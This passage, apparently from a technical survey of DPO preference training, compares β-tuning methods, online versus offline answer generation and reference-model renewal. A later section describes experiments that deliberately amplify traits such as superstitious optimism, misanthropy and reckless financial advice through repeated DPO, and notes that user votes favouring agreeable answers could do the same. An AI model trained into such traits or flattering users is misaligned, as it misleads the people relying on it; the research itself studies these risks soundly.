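$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

The bars mean that each probability is length-normalised. If the two answers in the earlier example, which start at 40% each, are one token long, the penalty is 0.001λ when they move to 70% and 7%, and 1.7λ when they move to 20% and 2%. The method keeps β as a hyperparameter and adds λ. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues report relative gains of over 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and over 9% on general benchmarks. The method also length-normalises the DPO loss, so isolating the effect of the penalty requires a comparison with length-normalised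 DPO.

Pre-DPO changes the reference model. Pan and colleagues train a model with DPO or SimPO, then go back to the original SFT model and train it again on the same pairs, with the first result as the reference. (Renewing the reference between rounds is different, because there the policy continues from where it stopped.) Pairs that the first run separated well now start with more weight:

| Margin reached in the first run (nats) | Starting weight at β = 0.01 | Starting weight at β = 0.1 |
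|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +40 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

At β = 0.01 the new reference barely changes the weights, so the second run may need a larger β than the first.

### Whether plain DPO had the same search

A new method can outperform plain DPO simply because its developers tried more settings for it. The table shows what tuning plain DPO received in the main comparisons. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled.

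| Method and test | Plain DPO | New method | Settings for plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO, Pythia 2.8B on HH | 51.5% | 57.1% | Default β of 0.1 and learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| β-DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 | 40.4% | 43.4% | Set-up from the SimPO paper |
| ε-DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3% | 46.4% | Score copied from the SimPO paper, whose authors tuned DPO |
| ε-DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8% | 35.6% | Same |
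| Learned prompt scale, Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer3 | 50% (by definition) | 65.3% | β of 0.05 and learning rate of 10⁻⁶ |

The first comparison is weak because Wu and colleagues tried nine values of α and five filtering ratios for β-DPO. They also found that HH pairs favour a small β, which suggests that plain DPO might have done better with β below 0.1.

ε-DPO started from β = 0.01, the value that the earlier search had found best for DPO, and then went through 12 combinations of ε and learning rate. It therefore benefited from DPO's search as well as its own. Its lead was also smaller on Arena-Hard, at 4.1 points for Llama and 0.9 for Mistral. A fairer test used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on HH, where Lee and colleagues ran both methods at the same four values of β. ε-DPO's best result was still ahead. Every run had the same learning rate, though, so this test doesn't show whether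 the lead would survive tuning it.

Khorasani and colleagues searched nine combinations of margin size and learning rate for their own losses, but their tuning grid doesn't include plain DPO. Pan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving DPO the same two-stage search as Pre-DPO. Pre-DPO's average gains over DPO and SimPO were also the smallest, at 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard. The method trains the model twice.

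Comparing scores across papers is even less reliable. Plain DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 26.8% in the SimPO paper but 21.0% when Wu and colleagues ran it. β-DPO's score of 23.6% falls between the two.

Khorasani and colleagues got much worse results when they tried to reproduce β-DPO. Their model won only 8.7% of comparisons with plain DPO and wrote answers more than twice as long. But they put the raw margin Δ into the formula instead of βΔ. Because β was 0.05, their α of 0.2 acted like an α of 4, twice the highest value Wu and colleagues tested. The result is weak evidence about β-DPO as designed, but it shows that a badly scaled adjustment can do a lot of damage.

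### What remains to tune

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, argue that most of these methods only reduce the number of settings or narrow the search. The paper's own search ranges suggest that even this overstates the benefit. It lists three values of β for plain DPO, but 24 combinations of α and filtering ratio for β-DPO, with β fixed at 0.1. For ε-DPO it lists three values of ε, using a β that had already been found by tuning DPO.

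The exception they name is SimPER, which has no β, margin or reference model. Its loss is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities minus that of the chosen answer's. In their results, SimPER scored 48.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 40.3% for DPO. However, it did worse than DPO on IFEval, and they found its training less stable.

Liao and colleagues present their own method, RMiPO, as free of manual tuning too. It uses SimPO's loss but adjusts the margin for each pair according to how much more the prompt raises the probability of the chosen answer than of the rejected one. However, they set β and the upper and lower limits of the margin by hand, using SimPO's search ranges. Changing the limits moved the Llama score between 47.5% and 50.4%, a range of 2.9 points, while RMiPO's lead over SimPER was 0.6 points. In RMiPO's favour, they used the same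 values for all four models.

SimPER and RMiPO still need a learning rate, which may be harder to choose than β. In Mahadik and colleagues' main sweep, the best learning rate changed with model size while the best overall β stayed the same, so automating β alone would have saved little searching.

A fair test of whether a new method produces better models than plain DPO would give both methods the same number of runs, counting pilot models as runs, and search the learning rate for both. It would select each method's best settings on evaluations not used in the final comparison, then repeat those runs with several seeds. For ε-DPO, it would also include a run in which every pair follows the same β schedule, to show whether adjusting β for individual pairs improves the results.

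Testing the claim that these methods remove the need for tuning requires a different experiment, because a high best score doesn't show that the settings were easy to find. Researchers would fix all of a method's settings on one model and dataset, then apply them unchanged to others. They would do the same with DPO's settings, then compare how far each method falls short of a fully tuned DPO run.

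## Experiments on how often to generate new answers and renew the reference model

Methods that adjust β keep the preference pairs fixed, and most also keep the reference model fixed, but developers can change both during training. In the most direct comparison, generating new answers every 5 to 100 updates scored about as well as generating them at every update, and both did much better than training on fixed pairs. The interval that works depends on the dataset's size and the optimiser's settings. Each renewal of the reference model also loosens the limit that β sets on how far the model can move from its starting point.

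Researchers were running DPO in rounds by the end of 2023. In early 2024, Guo and colleagues sampled answers from the current model throughout training and had another language model choose between them (*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*). Pang and colleagues soon applied repeated rounds to mathematics. They doubled the number of pairs in a single round to test whether extra data alone explained the gains, and concluded that updating the model also contributed.

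### From fixed pairs to new answers at every update

Lanchantin and colleagues started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied the synchronisation interval $s$, from never refreshing the generating model to refreshing it at every update. The mathematics runs used about 261,000 NuminaMath problems, and a program marked the answers. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the answers. They also trained models with GRPO, generating new answers at every update.

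The mathematics results are average accuracies over 50 sampled solutions per problem. AMC23 is a small set of competition problems.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO, $s$ = 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
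| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

The four methods that regenerate answers score within two points of one another on MATH500. The reported standard errors on that test are 1.1 to 1.3 points and reflect only the sampling of test answers, so the order of these four is weak evidence of which is better. The gap between them and offline DPO appears on all three tests.

For chat, the scores are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates and Arena-Hard scores, each from two judges:

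| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 10 | 81.6% | 61.1% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 5 | 78.7% | 58.5% | 60.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO, $s$ = 1 | 83.1% | 62.8% | 60.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1% | 55.0% | 54.3% |

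(The paper seems to have swapped the headings of the two middle columns, judging by its caption and a later table. In the corrected order, online DPO's AlpacaEval win rate with GPT-4o is 62.8%, and the 60.1% printed under that heading is an Arena-Hard score.)

Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of new answers. In mathematics, the online and semi-online runs renewed the reference model whenever they refreshed the generating model, while the offline run kept the original reference. Part of the gain could therefore come from a looser constraint. The chat runs all kept the original reference, but they made up to 1,500 updates of 32 pairs on 1,000 prompts, so each prompt was used up to 48 times. The online run had new answers each time, whereas an offline run of that length would have repeated the same 1,000 pairs. Part of the large gain in chat may come from having many more distinct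 pairs. A fair test would give the offline run 48 pairs per prompt, all written by the starting model.

The chat gains also had a cost. The online chat model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

### Why online DPO and GRPO score so similarly in mathematics

The similarity is less surprising once the gradients are written out. If the online run copied the reference model at every update, as the paper's description implies, then the policy and the reference were identical at the start of each step. Every margin was zero and every pair had a weight of exactly 0.5. For one problem, let $p$ be the share of the $N$ sampled answers that are right, and let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the average gradients of the log-probability over the right and wrong answers. The average updates are then in the directions

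$$\text{DPO: } \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad \text{GRPO: } N\,p\,(1-p)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

This comparison uses the paper's version of GRPO but leaves out its small KL penalty. That version subtracts the group average without normalising for answer length. On average, GRPO and DPO push the model in the same direction on each problem, but they weight the problems differently. GRPO gives a problem with four right answers out of eight about 2.3 times the weight of one with a single right answer, while DPO weights the two equally.

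β no longer holds the policy near anything in this run and only scales the gradient. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every right answer with every wrong one, and adding the GRPO loss to the result. Neither made much difference, as this calculation would suggest. The calculation doesn't cover the chat runs, where the reference stayed fixed and each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. There, online DPO led GRPO on three of the four measures and trailed on the fourth.

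DPO uses less memory per training step because it needs only two answers per prompt. A longer interval also lets the generating model generate all the answers for the coming interval in parallel while training continues.

### Models that learn more from other models' answers

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was already a capable chat model before these experiments. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) also tested weaker starting points in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They compared UltraFeedback's answers, which come from other models, with answers from the model being trained. The same small preference model labelled both sets. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

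| Starting model | Before DPO | One round on fixed answers | One round on own answers | Fixed answers, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 40.6% |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.9% |

In the first round, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from fixed answers as from its own. In the second, its own answers helped far more, while fixed answers reached only 23.8%. Llama did best with its own answers in both rounds, reaching 44.5%. Phi-2's changes are too small to conclude much from.

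Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and only later benefits from high-quality answers close to its own. This fits the coverage argument that a model learns little from its own answers if few of them are good. A developer starting from a model trained only with SFT therefore has a reason to run offline DPO first.

### Why an interval of 100 worked for one task and not the other

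Lanchantin and colleagues used quite different settings for the two tasks:

| Setting | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Adam ε | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Gradient clipping threshold | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Pairs per update | 64 | 32 |
| Reference renewed | With the generating model, except offline | Never |

GRPO used a β of 0.001 for both tasks and never renewed its reference.

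An interval of 100 updates gave the highest MATH500 score but made chat training unstable, possibly because the chat dataset had fewer prompts. In chat, 32 updates covered the full dataset, so with an interval of 100 the model trained on the same answers about three times before they were replaced. In mathematics, 100 updates used at most 6,400 pairs from a pool of more than 250,000 problems, so the model could see each pair just once. The number of passes over each batch of answers is therefore a more useful guide than the number of updates when adapting an interval to another dataset.

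Reuse can't be the whole explanation, because offline chat training reused its pairs even more and still improved the model. Lanchantin and colleagues say only that the interval was too unstable with their chat settings. With β ten times smaller and a fixed reference, the policy could change a lot before it generated the next answers. No run used the mathematics settings on chat, so the cause is still unknown.

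### Collapse in answer length and variety

When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the original reference model during online training on mathematics, answers sometimes shrank to almost nothing and the validation reward fell. Faster training made this more likely. Early in a run where this happened, the model's short answers were correct more often than its long ones, so the preference pairs favoured short answers. The answers also split into very short and very long groups, which they suspect contributed to the collapse. In a stable run with a renewed reference model, answers gradually got longer.

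One would expect a fixed reference to act as an anchor and prevent such a collapse. In the theory of Chen and colleagues, tying the reference to the original model makes it easier to guarantee that repeated training converges. The chat runs kept a fixed reference and did not collapse, even at the smaller β. Their answers did grow longer, because the reward model favoured length, so checkpoints were chosen by a length-normalised reward to compensate. The evidence that renewing the reference prevents collapse therefore comes from only one task and one starting model.

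Variety fell in mathematics too. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, dropped sharply in every mathematics regime except the offline one. The offline measurement used answers from the original model, so it may have missed a similar drop. Entropy fell less in chat. Adding a reward for entropy to the loss, at four strengths, did not reliably keep it stable. Low entropy is a particular problem for DPO because fewer questions produce a preference pair as the model's answers to them become more alike.

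Scores can also improve while answers to different prompts become less varied. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used online DPO to train 4-billion-parameter models to write stories. One highly rated checkpoint began 94% of its stories with the same line.

### Adam's ε

Lanchantin and colleagues often saw training diverge suddenly, and found that a larger ε in Adam made this rarer. When ε is tiny, a weight with almost no gradient still moves by a normal amount, mostly in response to noise. A larger ε shrinks these steps. It also slows learning, but according to the paper, a higher learning rate or a looser clipping threshold can offset this.

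The size of this effect depends on the ratio ε/β. Based on Kruzhilov's gradients for Qwen3-4B, an ε of 10⁻⁴ would shorten the first steps by about 6% at β = 0.1 but by about 40% at β = 0.01. The figures would differ for Llama, but combining ε from the mathematics runs with β from the chat runs would probably slow training noticeably. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on both tasks together, they used β = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁵, which keeps ε/β the same as in the mathematics runs.

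### What renewing the reference does to β

If the developer replaces the reference with the latest policy after every round, the total change in an answer's log-probability over $n$ rounds is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi_n(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{k-1}(y\mid x)}$$

Only the last term enters the loss in round $n$. The margin and the KL divergence both restart from zero, so β limits the change in each round but not the total change. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) notes this restart when explaining why it resets the reference at each stage.

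Renewing the reference model also gives more weight to pairs that the policy had already learned. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 40 nats has a gradient weight of 0.018. If the pair stays in the training data after renewal, its margin returns to zero and its weight rises to 0.5, about 28 times larger. Training then pushes the two answers further apart, even though the policy had already separated them widely.

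*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) presents keeping or renewing the reference model as a choice between two goals. A fixed reference keeps the policy within a certain KL divergence of the original model, while a renewed reference limits the size of each step but lets the policy move as far as needed to increase the reward. In the paper's experiments with models that solve problems by running Python code, renewing the reference gave better results on test problems like those in training. According to the paper, a fixed reference should do better on other kinds of task, where staying close to the original model preserves more of its abilities.

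One set-up in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) takes a middle course, in which the model generates new answers each round but training restarts from the initial model, which is also the reference. This renews the answers without letting drift accumulate across rounds.

### Trust-region DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested renewal without generating any new answers. Their method, trust-region DPO, trains on a fixed dataset and updates the reference in one of two ways. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ updates. A soft update mixes the policy's weights into the reference's:

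$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

The best interval for hard updates differed greatly between two experiments. For Llama-3 8B trained on UltraFeedback, the table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates. For Pythia 2.8B trained on Anthropic's HH data, it gives the new model's win and loss rates against plain DPO.

| Updates between renewals (τ) | Llama-3 8B, win rate | Pythia 2.8B, won / lost |
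|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26.4% | Not reported |
| 32 | 27.7% | Not reported |
| 64 | 24.3% | 29.6% / 51.0% |
| 128 | 21.7% | 39.8% / 40.0% |
| 256 | 20.3% | 41.0% / 35.0% |
| 512 | Not reported | 41.8% / 34.2% |
| 1,024 | Not reported | 42.8% / 34.6% |
| Never (plain DPO) | 18.2% | Equal by definition |

Renewing the reference model frequently helped Llama but harmed Pythia. Run length doesn't explain the difference, because the number of renewals was similar in both runs. For Llama, the reference was renewed every 32 updates (τ = 32) over about 478 updates, or 14 times. For Pythia, it was renewed every 64 updates (τ = 64) over about 1,256, or 19 times. Training became unstable when τ was below 16.

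The gain also depended on the starting model. For Llama-3-Instruct, which had already had preference training, hard updates raised the win rate only from 40.3% to 42.8%. The plain DPO scores for both Llama models came from the SimPO paper. Llama's update intervals were compared on AlpacaEval 2 itself, which slightly inflates the best interval's score, but not by as much as nine points.

Some of the benefit could come from a smaller effective β, since renewal lets the policy move further. To account for this, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the methods on Pythia 2.8B at values of β that gave the same KL from the SFT model. Plain DPO at β = 0.01 moved the policy as far from the SFT model as trust-region DPO at β = 0.03. A τ of 512 divides the Pythia run into three stretches, so the β/$n$ rule for $n$ rounds with full renewal gives the observed factor of three. The match is probably partly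 luck, because the last stretch is short and the policy doesn't reach the optimum in any of them.

At equal KL, the trust-region model still scored higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4. It also gave higher probabilities to both the chosen and the rejected answers, which suggests that less probability had moved to answers outside the dataset. A small simulation with 100 random seeds showed the same pattern. Renewing the reference model therefore seems to have effects beyond those of a lower β, at least for the model tested. The quality scores came from only 150 prompts, and the equal-KL test didn't include Llama, which had the largest gain.

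The soft updates are harder to interpret. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe them as happening at every step. With their recommended α of 0.6, the reference would trail the policy by less than one update on average. Hard updates every 64 steps leave the reference much further behind and still lost to plain DPO on Pythia, yet soft updates with α = 0.6 won 42.4% of comparisons and lost 32.4%. A developer should check how often the training software applies the update before using α = 0.6.

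Renewing the reference model can matter even more when answers are out of date. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with a different loss and a delay between generating answers and learning from them. Keeping the reference fixed lowered its method's accuracy by 13.6 points. With renewal, accuracy was still rising after 8,000 updates.

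The opposite mistake is to use a reference model that has already learned the preference pairs. *sDPO* (2024) splits a fixed dataset into portions and renews the reference between them. On the next portion, the original model gave the chosen answers log-probabilities that were on average 38.6 nats lower than those of the rejected answers, and the renewed reference narrowed this gap to 25.1 nats. A model already trained on that portion gave the chosen answers far higher log-probabilities relative to the rejected ones, which the paper considers an undesirable starting point. This can happen when the reference is a publicly released model, because its developers may have trained it on the same public dataset.

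### Choosing β and the learning rate for each round

Most iterative experiments keep β and the peak learning rate the same in every round. If the reference model is also renewed, this effectively weakens the regularisation as training goes on. Under the β/$n$ rule, using a β of about 0.3 in each round would keep the total drift over three rounds near what β = 0.1 would allow in one. The Pythia result supports the size of this correction, but nobody seems to have tested it as a rule for language models.

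The best β may also be larger when the reference is better. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained models against references other than their own SFT checkpoint. The best β was 0.01 or 0.02 with the SFT model as the reference, and larger with a stronger, compatible one. A Tülu 2 model benefited from a Llama 3 reference but not from a strong Mistral one, which suggests that compatibility matters. In iterative DPO the new reference is the policy itself, so the two are compatible, but whether the best β rises from round to round is untested.

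With a fixed reference, online training may work best at a much smaller β. Raychev and colleagues tried five values in online DPO for story writing, with a separate 32-billion-parameter judge rating the results. The peak rating rose from about 357 Elo points at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the smallest value tested, a gap that implies the second model would win about 99% of comparisons with the first. KL from the reference also rose, from 0.06 to 0.89 on the paper's smoothed scale. Ratings did not improve with every reduction in β, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The runs lasted only about 260 steps, and longer ones at 0.002 might over-optimise. The judge was also trained on votes on human-written stories, so it could miss the kind of sameness seen in the opening lines.

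The learning-rate schedule can restart each round or run once across all of them. *CoRe* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite search queries for a video platform, restarts a cosine schedule in each phase, when it builds a new set of pairs, and reports that the restarts stabilised training as the pairs changed. With a single schedule for the whole run, the last phases would train on the newest data with the smallest steps. But restarting the schedule while renewing the reference raises the learning rate just as the model's divergence from the reference returns to zero, so a lower peak in later rounds would be worth testing.

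The number of rounds also needs a limit. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) ran up to six rounds of DPO on a model that describes another model's internal activations in words. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, while repetition within each description kept growing. The paper chose its checkpoint by validation score instead of taking the last one.

### Errors in the labels over several rounds

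New answers need new labels, usually from a reward model, and its mistakes can build up. *TPMM-DPO* tested this by randomly swapping a share of the reward model's labels. It trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds with β = 0.1, renewing the reference model each round. The table gives win rates against the SFT model.

| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
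| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |

Ordinary iterative DPO kept improving with clean labels but got worse in the third round when 10% or more of the labels were swapped. The last column shows the paper's remedy, which uses a weighted average of the models from all rounds so far, including the starting model, as the reference instead of the latest policy. The weights are learned from the preference data. A plain average reached 63.7% with 10% of labels swapped, so the learned weights accounted for more than half of the gain.

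Merging also helped when the labels were clean, so it must do more than cancel noise. An average that includes the starting model is probably closer to that model than the latest policy is, which restores some of the constraint that renewing the reference removes. The results don't include a comparison with iterative DPO that keeps the SFT model as its reference in every round, which is simpler and might provide much of the same benefit.

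Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, asked whether iterative DPO's advantage comes from its separate reward model rather than from new answers. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same pairs, starting from the same checkpoint, and the reward model judged new answers more accurately. Their method, DP3O, stays offline but replaces each hard label with a target probability

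$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $\hat p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the chosen answer is better. Unless $q$ is 1, the best margin is finite, so DP3O also avoids the problem of unanimous labels. That can't be its only advantage, because cDPO, which uses the same fixed probability for every pair, did worse than plain DPO.

The table shows average win rates for Pythia 2.8B on the HH data, with a larger reward model standing in for the true preferences.

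| Labels swapped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, DP3O closed half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. It took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. It still scored nearly five points below iterative DPO, which may be because iterative DPO generates new answers, though Zhang and colleagues call the two methods' performance comparable. Iterative DPO got ahead only after all three rounds. It scored just 41.2% after the first, probably in part because each round used a third of the prompts.

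With 45% of the labels swapped, the reward model had learned little, and iterative DPO did far worse than offline training. Each round chose the pair of answers that the reward model separated most confidently, which favours its largest errors. The reward model is therefore worth checking against trusted labels on the policy's own answers before switching from fixed pairs to generated ones. Lanchantin and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their mathematics runs because a program could compare each final answer with a known solution.

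## Experiments on whether repeated DPO amplifies a model's traits

Repeated rounds of DPO can strengthen a trait such as flattery or optimism if the chosen answers keep showing slightly more of it than the rejected ones. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that traits grew reliably when each round continued from the latest model, but mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original. However, their labels always favoured the newer model's answers, so the experiment tests the effect of a consistent preference, not of repetition alone.

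### The training loop

Roe and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to show one of four traits: "lucky" (superstitious optimism), "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), misanthropy, and misalignment, which here meant reckless financial advice. Each run followed the same loop:

1. Train the original model with DPO on 100 pairs. The chosen answers express the trait strongly, and the rejected ones come from the original model. The result is the seed model.
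2. Sample answers from the latest model to open-ended questions about everyday problems, and label them as chosen.
3. Sample answers from the original model, and label them as rejected.
4. Train the latest model on these pairs for one epoch, with a copy from the start of the cycle as the reference.
5. Return to step 2.

β ranged from 0.025 to 0.4, and the learning rate normally fell from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ within each cycle. A cycle had 40, 80, 120 or 160 pairs in batches of two, which gives 20 to 80 updates. All the runs used LoRA.

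GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 test questions per trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, it scored at least 15 points above the seed model. A single high score is enough to meet this rule, so a steady rise across cycles is better evidence of amplification than the number of qualifying runs alone.

### Continuing from the latest model or restarting

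For the lucky trait, every run with 80 or more pairs per cycle met the rule, whatever its β. Scores kept rising from cycle to cycle, in some runs until the trait was extreme. The early models had scored close to the original, so even a trait that the judge could barely detect was enough to start the process. Bliss also grew strongly and misanthropy moderately, but misalignment hardly grew at all. (The online summary of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* lists sycophancy as well, but the paper reports DPO results only for these four traits.)

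Growth was less reliable with 40 pairs per cycle. The effect of β is clearest in the three lucky runs that became incoherent. One used 120 pairs at β = 0.025, and the other two used 160 pairs at β = 0.025 and β = 0.05. These runs combined many updates with a small β, which lets pairs keep their weight in the gradient for longer. Higher learning rates also made models incoherent.

In the restarted runs, where the original model was both the starting point and the reference, lucky and misanthropy scores stayed near the original model's. The exception was a lucky run with a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per cycle. Its score stopped growing after the second cycle, but Roe and colleagues still count the run as amplification in their main text. In an appendix, they describe the general trend as persistence.

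The number of updates doesn't explain the whole contrast, because one restarted cycle of 600 pairs strengthened the trait only slightly, despite having as many updates as five continued cycles of 120. Restarted and continued cycles differ in their starting weights and their reference model. Continued cycles renew the reference each time, which removes the limit on total drift. The study has no run that continues from the latest weights while keeping the original reference, so it can't show which difference matters more.

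### How strongly the labels push

A short calculation gives the effect of these labels if training reached its optimum. Take two answers, A and B, that either model could write. A appears as chosen and B as rejected with a probability proportional to $\pi_{j-1}(A)\,\pi_0(B)$, where $\pi_{j-1}$ is the latest model and $\pi_0$ the original. The reverse happens with a probability proportional to $\pi_{j-1}(B)\,\pi_0(A)$. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is $D_{j-1}$, the latest model's margin for A over B measured from the original model. The DPO loss is lowest when βΔ equals these log-odds, so the next model's margin is

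$$D_j = \left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)D_{j-1} \;\text{ (continued)}, \qquad D_j = \frac{1}{\beta}\,D_{j-1} \;\text{ (restarted)}$$

| β | Growth per cycle, continued | Growth per cycle, restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 41 times | 40 times |
| 0.1 | 11 times | 10 times |
| 0.4 | 3.5 times | 2.5 times |

With unlimited pairs and complete training, restarting would barely help at the lower values of β. The restarted runs were probably stable because they had too few updates to move the model far towards the optimum. Suppose one cycle can raise the trait score by at most 10 points. Five continued cycles can add up to 50 points, while a restarted model never gets more than 10 points above the original. Restarting would therefore work by limiting the total amount of training, and longer cycles would make it less effective.

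If both answers came from the latest model and a coin toss decided which was chosen, the best margin for every pair would be zero, and the trait would change only by chance. Roe and colleagues do not report this control, but they did try taking the rejected answers from the model two cycles back, and the lucky trait still grew reliably. They expect a trait to grow whenever the model writing the rejected answers shows less of it than the model writing the chosen answers.

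That condition could hold outside the laboratory if users consistently prefer agreeable answers and a developer keeps training on their votes. Restarting from the original model would guard against this but also discard useful improvements, and the summary of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* calls restarting "likely unrealistic".

### The cost in coherence

GPT-4o-mini still rated most of the amplified lucky models as coherent, but average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth cycle in the DPO example that Roe and colleagues examined. A bliss model trained at β = 0.1 answered with strings of fragments such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." A judge model's coherence score can therefore miss damage that counting characters per sentence would catch.

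They also measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer. It rose along with the trait in the lucky runs, so those models weren't converging on a single answer the way the policy does in Chen and colleagues' collapse theorem. It fell sharply only in the three runs that became incoherent, after the second or third cycle.

### Why imitation rarely amplified traits

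The same study repeated the loop with SFT on the previous model's answers, without rejected answers. Exact imitation would keep a trait constant, and imperfect imitation usually weakens it. Traits mostly persisted or faded, but the lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 sampled answers per cycle. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

Roe and colleagues reran the SFT settings that had shown amplification. When they kept the same seed model and changed only the later random seeds, 43 of 170 runs amplified a trait, and in 36 of those the trait was hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 did. In a third setting, where models imitated free-form documents, 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait.

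Continuing from the latest model made little difference to imitation. Hopelessness amplified in 16 of 30 repeat runs with continued training and in 20 of 30 with restarts, and continued training on documents produced no amplification. Continuing from the latest model is therefore not enough to amplify traits reliably. DPO seems to push a model beyond its predecessor because it contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones.

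These results are compatible with the proof in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) that repeated learning from a model's own outputs always amplifies bias, though the two seem to conflict. The theorem treats each model as a Bayesian learner that starts from the same prior and passes examples of its most probable hypothesis to the next. Without filtering, the chain converges on a hypothesis that the prior already favours. A trait that researchers add through a few seed examples is not part of the original model's prior, so it can fade after restarts without contradicting the theorem.

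Imitation can still strengthen a bias in some models. In Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, GPT-2 became more politically skewed, mainly to the right, with each cycle of training on its own text about US politics. Three countermeasures failed to stop this, even when they controlled the general decline in quality. GPT-2 is much smaller and older than Qwen3-4B, and it may have leaned right before the cycles began.

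### Longer answers in self-rewarding loops

In practice, a language model often chooses between the answers, and its preferences may be consistent even if nobody intended them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and judge them itself, scoring each answer out of five on three separate passes. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair for DPO, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷. Each round started from the model trained in the previous round.

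| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

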